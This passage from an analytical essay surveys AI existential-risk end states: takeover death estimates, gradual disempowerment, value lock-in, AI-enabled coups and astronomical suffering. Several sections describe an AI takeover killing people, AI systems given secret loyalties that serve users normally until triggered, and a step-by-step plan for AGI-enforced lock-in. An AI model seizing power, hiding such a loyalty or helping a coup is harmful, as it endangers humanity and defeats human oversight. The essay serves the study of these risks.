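The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt gives as about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. Expected deaths are therefore

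0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

or about half of the people now living. Greenblatt doesn't derive the 35%, but his other figures come close to it. In cases where humanity survives, they imply that the takeover kills about 21% of people and industrial expansion about 16%. If those risks are independent, they kill about 34% between them, and active motives add a little more.

The 50% figure averages over very different worlds, and few of them need involve half of humanity dying. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, and he thinks the split between death and survival rarely affects what anyone should do. He later became more pessimistic in the comments, raising the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, from about 25% to perhaps 35%. He also put the chance of something "effectively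 like extinction" at perhaps 25%, and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction accounted for much of the change.

### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025), expect a takeover to kill everyone. They disagree with Greenblatt mostly about whether AI systems would have even a slight motive to spare humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, they argue that an AI system that behaves well 95% of the time isn't 95% kind, and won't necessarily give humanity a share of the future.

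A slight preference for humans would also interact with all the system's other preferences. People who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children, if they could, and an AI system that liked to preserve humans would probably prefer to make some changes too. "Free people getting what they want" can also be interpreted in many ways. A system might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might govern people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them instead. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. Soares had made the general point more strongly in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he said that making a highly capable AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

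They also don't expect ordinary trade to protect anyone. Economists teach that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that this does not guarantee that the weaker party keeps its land. Europeans sometimes found it more profitable to take Native Americans' land than to trade with them, because the land could be worth more than the labour of the people living on it.

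Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on this dispute. One reader put the chance that AI systems would care even a little, counting both kindness and trade, at 10 to 15% at most. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% in the first calculation, and changing nothing else, lowers the chance that a small motive protects people from 68% to 12%. Industrial expansion would then kill most or all people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

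The other objections in the comments concern what "caring a little" means. One reader argued that someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents does not spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. Similarly, a galaxy may be only a billionth of what an AI system could reach, but it still contains a hundred billion stars, and the system might always prefer the stars. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up that billionth. He thinks such motives are fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Other readers answered that humans acquired this restraint by evolving among other humans, and that AI systems have a different history. Nobody has yet observed a system with the power to make such a choice, so neither side has much direct evidence.

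Readers also thought that Greenblatt had underestimated the risk of violence. They argued that an AI system only slightly more capable than humanity would still face threats from missiles, sabotage or a rival AI, and that once it had enough robots, it could remove the human threat with a lethal virus. Greenblatt had given weight to the fact that coups usually kill few people. His critics replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI system may not need one. He conceded part of this, but answered that a system gaining power steadily has reason to avoid mass killing, because it could provoke a stronger response. The critics seem right that coups are a weak comparison, but that doesn't show that killing everyone would be the safest plan for an AI system.

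Part of the disagreement is only about definitions. Several of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe contain living people, whom an AI system has edited, confined or copied into a computer. Greenblatt would count some of these futures as extinction under his wide definition of death. Under the biological definition, the edited and confined people would be disempowered survivors.

### Losing influence without a takeover

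People could also lose their influence without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because societies cannot function without people. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence, even if each advance in AI were small.

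Firms now need workers, who influence what firms produce by spending their wages. If AI systems do the work and make most business decisions, human spending becomes a shrinking share of demand. Governments have a reason to listen to citizens because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that could tax AI companies and staff its offices and army with machines would have less need of its citizens' consent, much like a state funded by oil. Culture has always passed through human minds. If AI systems produce and exchange most of it, ideas can spread without being good for people, or even interesting to them.

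These changes reinforce one another. Firms that profit from automation can lobby against laws that would slow it, while AI-made culture may persuade people to welcome it. Nobody has to intend the result, and each step may look sensible to the manager or minister who takes it. A company that keeps slow human committees in charge risks losing business to one that doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to look after themselves, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Disempowerment could therefore stop short of extinction or lead to it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a future in which humans survive and live well but permanently lose control as a likely outcome, assuming AI systems have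 at least a slight regard for human welfare. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control.

### Could people reverse it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend but none that slows it, so their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks history makes this implausible. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. The expectation of mass unemployment could likewise lead to strikes, new parties or bans before most of the jobs had gone. Some countries might then automate while others refuse, or the trend might reverse. Jedlička does not find this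 especially comforting, since it could involve serious social conflict.

The criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it applies more to the early stages than the late ones. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts work because governments need the tax. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose this leverage as the process advances. They would have to resist while they were still needed, when the harm might not yet be obvious.

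Other critics doubt that AI systems would end up with the power. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their positions, and they can use AI systems to do so if those systems reliably follow their instructions. Competition wouldn't necessarily force them out, because an AI system could run a company as ruthlessly as any rival and still let the owners decide how to spend the profits. This is a good argument against humanity's complete disempowerment, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who isn't an owner. It also assumes that the owners will notice in time if the systems stop following instructions.

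### Is disempowerment always bad?

Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about gradual disempowerment, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline were other humans, whose lives plainly mattered, but nobody knows whether the AI systems that replaced us would have experiences.

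If they did, human control might itself be wrong. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that controlling oneself is usually good but controlling others can amount to slavery. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has gone further and asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed us and took our place, since humans also succeeded earlier forms of life.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that humanity should one day build minds that surpass it, and that the welfare of such minds matters whatever they are made of. They object to killing people to make room for them, and they expect that an AI built in haste would leave no one in the galaxies who could enjoy them. Their objection therefore depends on a prediction about what the AI systems would be like and would not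 apply to every possible successor.

The most favourable case is a world run by AI systems that have kept human values. It would still be disempowerment if people could no longer affect what happened, but on Greaves's test it would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroyed a large part of the future's expected value. The future might even go better than it would have under human control. That depends on what "kept" means. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a system that has learned every human value except the love of novelty, and repeats the same best day forever. Even a perfect copy of human values could be a problem if it never changed, because later generations might find this century's morality as bad as we find the morality of several thousand years ago. To avoid this, the AI systems would have to let people go on changing their minds, and would have to act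 differently when they did. But people would then still have some influence over the future, so it is doubtful whether they would be disempowered at all.

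## Is lock-in an end state of its own?

Lock-in is a separate end state in one fairly narrow case, where people survive and still hold power but their values can no longer change. In other cases, the word mostly describes worlds that already count as disempowerment, or something that isn't an end state at all. Writers use the word differently, so a list that puts "lock-in" beside "extinction" can mean different things depending on who wrote it.

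Some writers use "lock-in" to mean a condition of the world, such as a dictatorship that never falls or a morality that never develops. Grey and Segerie discuss value lock-in separately from the concentration of power, and their worry is the loss of moral progress. A list of end states can include lock-in in this sense, though the category will overlap with disempowerment.

Ord describes extinction, collapse and dystopia as futures the world gets locked into. In his account, lock-in makes each of them permanent, so it would be a property of end states rather than a separate one to list beside extinction.

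Lock-in can also mean a process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* treats it as one of three mechanisms that reinforce one another and end in irreversible disempowerment. In its scenario, institutions write the values of 2026 into the AI systems that allocate resources, people's moral views change, and by 2050 the systems work against preferences that their training never covered. This kind of lock-in is part of the path to disempowerment, so it should not be listed as an end state.

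The choice of meaning affects the total risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 5%, disempowerment at 10% and lock-in at 8%, and the first two exclude each other. If lock-in is a condition, and six of its eight percentage points are dictatorships that also count as disempowerment, the total is 17%, not 23%. If lock-in means permanence, the figures contradict one another, because extinction and disempowerment are both permanent and lock-in would have to be at least 15% likely. If lock-in is always a step towards disempowerment, the total is 15%, and the 8% is the part of the disempowerment risk that comes about through lock-in. It is clearest to keep "lock-in" for the condition, and to call the feature "permanence" and the process "entrenchment".

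In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at some moment if its long-run form was uncertain beforehand and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. For example, people in 2040 might see ten moral outlooks that could plausibly govern the world in the year 3000, while people in 2060 see only two. Values would then have locked in to a large extent, even if those two outlooks kept alternating.

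In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill calls the definition based on uncertainty the best he knows, though he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. Defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave would exclude rulers who could change their minds but never do, which he considers a central case. Defining it as a state that persists could exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts. The definition based on uncertainty covers both cases, but it has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say how much uncertainty has to disappear. It also identifies when an event happens, not what the world is like afterwards, so extinction would easily satisfy it.

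### Values and power

**Value lock-in** means that the values guiding a society stop changing, and **power lock-in** means that the same people or the same group stay in control. Either can occur without the other.

| | The same people keep power | Power can change hands |
|---|---|---|
| **Values stay fixed** | An immortal dictator enforces one creed forever | Free voters design their children to share the morality of 2040, and every election confirms it |
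| **Values can change** | An immortal dictator adopts a new creed every century | The world today |

Both dictators have disempowered nearly everybody else, so their worlds already count as disempowerment, provided that one man's influence does not count as humanity's. Lock-in is the only end state that describes the voters' world, because they could repeal any law they like without a ruler or machine stopping them, but they never will.

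MacAskill gives a reason to take such a world seriously. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in a similar way, parents who could choose their children's values might unintentionally stop that progress. Adults might also learn to alter their own minds. A zealot could remove his capacity to doubt his religion, and ordinary people might feel strong social pressure to make their disgust at some hated opinion unshakeable.

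AI assistants could produce a milder form of lock-in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a "trust trap". An assistant that closely matches its user's preferences wins the user's trust, the user relies on it more, and its growing influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. If the assistant also flatters the user, it hides the mismatch between those preferences and the user's current ones, which would otherwise have prompted a correction. The user can still overrule the assistant, but only after noticing a reason to. This mechanism is plausible, but it is at most the start of a pathway to an end state. People can change assistants, argue with friends or have children who reject their views, and anyone claiming that the lock-in is permanent would have to explain why none of this would end it.

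### How could advanced AI make it last?

Rulers have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. But rulers die, they cannot fix their successors' values, and their institutions gradually change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. In MacAskill's retelling, a country, company or alliance with unrivalled military power wants a constitution to last indefinitely, and it proceeds as follows.

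1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal machines.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
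4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working systems, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

Loyal staff matter as much as accurate copies. Dictators depend on police officers, censors and generals, but able subordinates are dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators have therefore usually preferred loyalty to talent and governed badly as a result. AI could let them watch their subordinates more closely, for instance by flagging a change in a local official's spending, or replace them altogether. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo,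 the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator who could design a population that sincerely approved of him might not need the police.

The remaining threat to lock-in is outside rivals. A single dominant power would have none, but lock-in does not strictly require such a power. If defence became much easier than attack, several powers could each preserve their own system indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this is plausible for star systems, which are so far apart that whoever settled one first might keep it for good. Countries could also bind each other by treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that such a treaty could stay in force even after both sides regretted it.

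A regime doesn't need all this technology when it takes power. It might have just enough control to last ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last realistic chance to remove the regime could therefore come well before anyone has built a machine that can enforce a constitution forever.

The argument assumes that AGI arrives, that its makers can give it a precise goal that survives further learning, that its robots can defeat any resistance, and that no outside force intervenes. The assumption about goals is demanding because it requires much success in preventing misalignment. If the makers failed, the same copying and checking might preserve the AI system's own goals instead, and the result would be an AI takeover.

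### Would it really last?

The economist Robin Hanson objected to an earlier version of this case in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software "consistently rots" even though it never dies of old age.

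The stored original answers part of this, since no city can bring back its founders. But it protects the constitution better against accidental changes than against reinterpretation. An AGI that keeps learning may reach new conclusions about what its constitution requires. Suppose the text protects "persons", and two centuries later most minds are partly biological and partly digital. The reloaded original would have to decide what the word covers in a world it had never seen, and its answer might differ from what the people who wrote the constitution expected.

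Hanson also thought that MacAskill's argument required one power to pull suddenly ahead of all the others, which Hanson considers unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies less on this, because treaties, strong defences and escape velocity could each work more slowly. But MacAskill still expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds itself up, to leave one country or alliance far ahead. Hanson also argued that even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but this hardly matters to anyone living under the regime.

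Gunitsky begins his sceptical argument with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. A robot king kills his ministers and his family because he cannot trust them, then has his body extended through the capital until nobody is left who could betray him. He falls asleep, and his dreams begin to plot against him. A real regime could have a similar problem if every soldier is a copy of one system, because a single hidden flaw could affect the whole army at once.

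### Seizing power with AI that obeys

Lock-in through a human ruler requires somebody to take power first. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how that might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Any coup today needs the cooperation of many people, and soldiers can refuse to fire while officials can refuse to work. If AI systems do those jobs, a few people may be enough. In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson described three forms this could take:

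- **Military coup.** Plotters subvert a country's existing armed forces, which by then depend on AI.
- **Self-built hard power.** A private group builds AI-controlled forces of its own.
- **Autocratisation.** An elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his office.

Any of these would be harder to detect if someone had given the AI systems a secret loyalty during development, so that the systems served their official users normally until called on to act.

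Solving misalignment would not remove the risk of an AI-enabled coup, because a system that overthrows a government on its owner's orders is doing what its owner intended. A secretly loyal system also does what one person intended, though it betrays all its other users. Reliable AI might even make a coup more tempting, because plotters would have less reason to worry that the machines would keep the seized power for themselves.

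*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them want. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader are less likely, at about 8% in total, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and stop it.

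These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. They are also conditional. If there were a 60% chance that both assumptions hold, the risk from such worlds would be

0.60 × 0.23 ≈ 14%.

Control by 25 people is not yet a lasting end state. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power alone does not establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that one must also explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. Escape velocity is one explanation for why they fail. As for the harm, MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but he doubts that many would, because people who seize power are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument.

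AI systems could help prevent illegitimate concentrations of power by refusing to take part in them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which directs Claude to refuse such requests even when they come from Anthropic. A model that does this can't simply be obedient, and its refusal protects people only if nobody can quietly train it out. Refusal would probably work better against an open coup than against an elected leader who weakens the courts one lawful step at a time, because the system would have to judge at which step the leader's actions became illegitimate.

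### Futures that survive and fall short

A locked-in world may be pleasant and still waste most of what was possible. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as preventing extinction. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the best futures are a narrow target and that even a world of abundance could be a moral catastrophe. For example, people might become immensely rich and spend whole galaxies on temples to a god who does not exist.

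A common objection is that nobody alive today can do much about this. Extinction lasts, but over millions of years the effects of anything else will wash out. MacAskill replies that extinction is less special than it looks. If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives a chance of around 50% that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both chances as one half, the region would stay empty in only

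0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

of cases. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first appears.

The case for preventing an AI takeover also depends on comparing civilisations, because the AIs would probably build one of their own. MacAskill suspects that most readers would judge it worse than ours. But people willing to make that comparison have no strong reason to refuse others, such as comparing the futures that American and Chinese dominance would lead to. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or disempowerment by AI.

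This conflicts with Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a hypothetical counterexample in which terrorists with engineered viruses pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would reduce the risk to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

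Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Write b for doing nothing and x for creating the government. The gain from creating it is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

If the future without the government is worth 100, this comes to (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because only the first term counts.

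The example also shows that some harmful lock-ins are not existential catastrophes, since a loss of 5% is too small to meet Greaves's test. A list of existential catastrophes should therefore include only the worst lock-ins, but a list of lasting conditions can also include milder lock-ins, such as the world government.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless, but *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that claim. The claim might hold if every decent society eventually converged on the best arrangements, or if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than the alternatives. The paper counters that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, and that groups with different values might divide the stars between them, so the share of the universe's resources put to good use could be anything from none to all.

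Defenders of Bostrom can answer that he offered only a rule of thumb, which would still work well if most bad lock-ins destroyed nine tenths of the future's value rather than one twentieth. Rival governments would also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values should govern it. The practical dispute is partly about how much value a typical lock-in would destroy, and nobody has much evidence about that.

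### Can lock-in be good?

The definition doesn't require the values or institutions to be bad. A ban on slavery that no later government would ever lift meets it, and so does a treaty that permanently ends war. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something similar. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted, in modified form, for over 250 years, and AI-enforced institutions might one day make them last much longer. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore recommends avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur.

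Calling lock-in a catastrophe, like calling disempowerment one, therefore requires a separate value judgement. That judgement is difficult because people usually approve of their own values. A society that had fixed its morality in 1700 would probably have made slavery permanent, and many of its members would have considered that a success.

People today could make a similar mistake, which is a reason to lock in as little as possible, and to do it late. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws could lapse unless governments renew them, and that a temporary ban on settling space could prevent an early rush to claim it. MacAskill recognises in his book that some institutions may have to last in order to keep other choices open, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson replies that such institutions could defeat their own purpose, because an authority strong enough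 to limit competition between nations, or to hold off change while humanity reflects, would also be strong enough to impose its own values. For example, a world government created to enforce a ban on slavery might restrict far more than the ban itself, which leaves people free to change almost everything else.

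## Where does astronomical suffering fit?

Astronomical suffering can accompany extinction, disempowerment or lock-in, because it concerns how much misery the future contains rather than who is alive, who has influence or what can still change. It could also happen while humanity is free, rich and in charge.

### How much suffering is astronomical?

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks, or suffering risks, as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the future suffering that people would otherwise expect and could influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) instead requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

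These definitions can give different results. Suppose people expect the future to contain a million times as much avoidable suffering as Earth's history. An event that added a hundred times as much suffering as Earth's history would easily pass Sotala and Gloor's test, but it would increase the expected total by only one part in ten thousand. The comparison with the past is easier to apply, because nobody has a good estimate of how much suffering to expect.

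Baumann (2018) explains in *A typology of s-risks* that an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Even factory farming is too small to qualify, although it was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, according to DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Suffering on the scale of an s-risk probably requires far more minds than Earth now holds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10¹⁶ minds, over a million times the number of people alive today.

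Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome by how the suffering compares with everything else:

- **Astronomical suffering outcome:** at some time, a fraction of the population suffers so badly that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- **Net suffering outcome:** at some time, more people have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- **Pan-generational net suffering outcome:** the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones across everyone who will ever live.

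None of these definitions requires the suffering to last. Greaves's case of the sadist, in which the torture ends within a century, would meet the first definition and might meet all three. Suffering is an end state only if it also continues with no realistic way to stop it. This could happen if the mechanisms that could preserve a constitution forever were to preserve the cause of the suffering instead.

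### How it could come about

Baumann divides s-risks by mechanism, so the best-known classification of this end state is pathway-first.

In an **incidental** s-risk, suffering is a side effect. The most efficient way for someone to get what they want causes suffering, and they do not care enough to choose another way. Factory farming works like this on a smaller scale, since most people who buy cheap meat have no wish to hurt animals. Digital workers could be the next case. Pain evolved to steer animals away from damage, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence that built worker systems might therefore give them something like pain. Sotala and Gloor add that it might leave out happiness. On one psychological theory, positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and friendships. A superintelligence that supplied its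 workers with everything they needed might see no use for that.

Simulations could also cause astronomical suffering as a side effect. DiGiovanni imagines a civilisation that wants to predict what aliens it might meet and so simulates the evolution of many kinds of life. If the simulations were detailed enough, the simulated animals might really feel hunger and fear, and removing those feelings would make the predictions less accurate.

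Efficiency can also reduce suffering, however. Machines have reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells might one day be cheaper than meat from factory farms. The risk of astronomical suffering therefore depends heavily on whether minds that never suffer can work as well as minds that do, which nobody knows.

An **agential** s-risk comes from someone who intends harm, out of sadism, hatred or a wish to punish. MacAskill's worry about the character of dictators applies here, and DiGiovanni adds that sadistic people tend to be good at manipulation, which would help them gain power. With advanced technology, a cruel ruler could keep victims alive indefinitely or create new ones.

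Threats can have the same result without any cruelty. Suppose two AI systems claim the same group of stars, and only one cares about the welfare of other minds. The indifferent system threatens to create trillions of minds in agony unless its rival withdraws. The rival refuses, since giving in would invite more threats, and the indifferent system carries out the threat so that others will believe it next time. Both would have done better to divide the stars. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to have a reason to avoid such conflicts, but human states also have a reason to avoid them and still go to war.

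A **natural** s-risk involves no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and wildlife on a great many other planets might too. Baumann finds this less worrying than the other kinds, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. If people spread wildlife to other planets, the s-risk would be incidental rather than natural.

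*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) gives a more recent classification, based on how people lose control of the outcome: human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. The last category matters because solving misalignment would not remove it. An AI system that faithfully copied the values of a society with factory farms might see nothing wrong with treating digital minds the way that society treats farmed animals.

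### Vast suffering in every kind of world

Sotala and Gloor give an example in which humans keep all their power. The makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Most owners might build something pleasant, but some of the eight billion would surely use their territory for cruelty. The total suffering could be astronomical, even though nobody has died or lost their influence and each owner can change what happens on their territory at any time.

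Astronomical suffering could accompany disempowerment, lock-in or human extinction. An AI system could keep disempowered humans in comfort through the labour of digital workers who suffer. Lock-in could make a creed that glorified suffering permanent. After human extinction, the AI systems that replaced us might suffer, or create others that did.

Astronomical suffering is hard to place in a scheme that sorts by outcome. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin classifies catastrophes other than AI takeovers by asking whether humans go extinct and, if not, whether the permanent social order looks horrible. Suffering AI systems fall under "non-anthropocentric disasters", where the world does not look like a dystopia. Martin gives this category question marks instead of ratings because its severity depends partly on one's philosophy. But "Hell on Earth", a scenario in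 which extremist values perpetuate suffering indefinitely, falls under "decay", along with failing infrastructure and the spread of dangerous weapons. Martin separates these two futures, though both are full of suffering, because the scheme sorts by what happens to human society.

### Can AI systems suffer?

Most of these scenarios assume that AI systems can suffer, which philosophers dispute. Baumann (2017) thinks most experts accept that digital sentience is possible in theory, but says there is no reliable way to detect it, especially in systems very different from a human brain. People might therefore create vast numbers of suffering minds without noticing, or sacrifice a great deal to protect machines that feel nothing.

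The likelihood of accidental suffering also depends on what can suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple algorithms can suffer, a system that ignored their suffering would probably run huge numbers of them. If suffering requires something more specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, it would happen by accident much less often.

If no digital system can suffer, s-risks are limited to cases involving humans, animals or other living things. An AI system that killed all humans and filled the galaxy with unfeeling machines would then cause no astronomical suffering, unless it also bred animals or left them alive on a very large scale.

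### Are s-risks existential risks?

Writers differ on whether "existential risk" includes s-risks. Althaus and Gloor keep the two separate, while Grey and Segerie do not. In the comments on *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk*, one reader wanted a word that covers both, and another replied that "x-risk" already means an existential risk or something worse.

Althaus and Gloor give an example that distinguishes s-risks from existential risks. Suppose the future will contain 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. This is an s-risk because the number of victims is enormous, but it is hardly an existential risk because almost all of humanity's potential is intact.

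Greaves's test, which asks whether an event removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, shows how much this depends on one's values. Count each happy life as +1 and each unhappy life as −w, where w is the weight given to suffering. The event then destroys

w × 10²⁵ ÷ 10³⁵ = w ÷ 10¹⁰

of the future's value. If suffering and happiness count equally, that is one part in ten billion, far below any reasonable threshold. If w is a hundred billion, the loss is ten times the value of the whole future, which becomes worse than nothing. Two people could agree on every fact about this event and disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

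It seems best to treat existential risk and s-risk as overlapping categories. A future in which everyone suffers terribly and permanently belongs to both. Extinction that leaves no sentient beings is only an existential risk, while a vast, happy civilisation in which a small fraction suffers may be only an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor similarly call futures with negative overall value the worst existential risks, but say that lesser suffering outcomes need not be as bad as extinction.

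### When preventing extinction raises the risk

If humanity dies out and nothing replaces it, no one will build digital workers that suffer. Preventing extinction therefore keeps both vast suffering and a wonderful future possible. Althaus and Gloor compare this to buying lottery tickets, some of which are astronomically unpleasant. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", their term for the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering.

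Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 98% chance of a good future with 100 units of happiness and a 2% chance of a terrible one with 1,000 units of suffering. An empty universe is worth 0. With w again as the weight on suffering, survival is worth

0.98 × 100 − w × 0.02 × 1,000 = 98 − 20w.

If suffering and happiness count equally, survival has an expected value of 78 and is well worth having. If suffering counts ten times as much, the expected value is −102. The break-even weight is 4.9, the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering.

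Nobody knows the ratio of future happiness to suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists put it at a million to one, which they consider much too high given how little anyone can foresee. Carl Shulman argues that if future civilisations can make matter that produces pleasure or pain with extreme efficiency, even a slight preference for pleasure would probably tip the total towards happiness. Sotala and Gloor reply that the same technology would make threats more terrible, so it would make net suffering less likely but astronomical suffering more likely.

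The calculation changes if AI is what kills everyone. Suppose the AI system that replaces humanity has a 5% chance of causing the same 1,000 units of suffering, and otherwise creates nothing that feels. Extinction is then worth −50w instead of 0, and survival is better by

(98 − 20w) − (−50w) = 98 + 30w,

which is positive however much weight one gives to suffering. With these numbers, somebody who cares mainly about suffering might have no reason to prevent extinction by a virus but a strong reason to prevent extinction by AI. The end state has the same name in both cases, and what makes the difference is what the pathway leaves behind.

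Individual measures can have mixed effects too. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which might save humanity but leave the survivors to rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering. Tomasik does not recommend opposing it, because many people care about humanity's spread into space, and would rather work to make that future good if it happens.

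The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, objects to the trade-off without adding up happiness and suffering. It seems acceptable to drive a little less carefully when rushing an injured person to hospital, but not to endanger pedestrians in the same way just to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson considers a large happy future the second kind of benefit, because the happy people would not be deprived of anything if they never existed. The victims of a terrible future would also be different people from those who would have enjoyed a good one, and they cannot consent to the gamble. Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering.

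This is a serious objection to preventing extinction purely for the sake of future happiness. It is a weaker objection to preventing extinction to save the eight billion people who would die, because saving them is much more like the drive to the hospital. Knutsson counts those deaths, but treats them like any other mass death and denies that extinction adds a separate moral concern.

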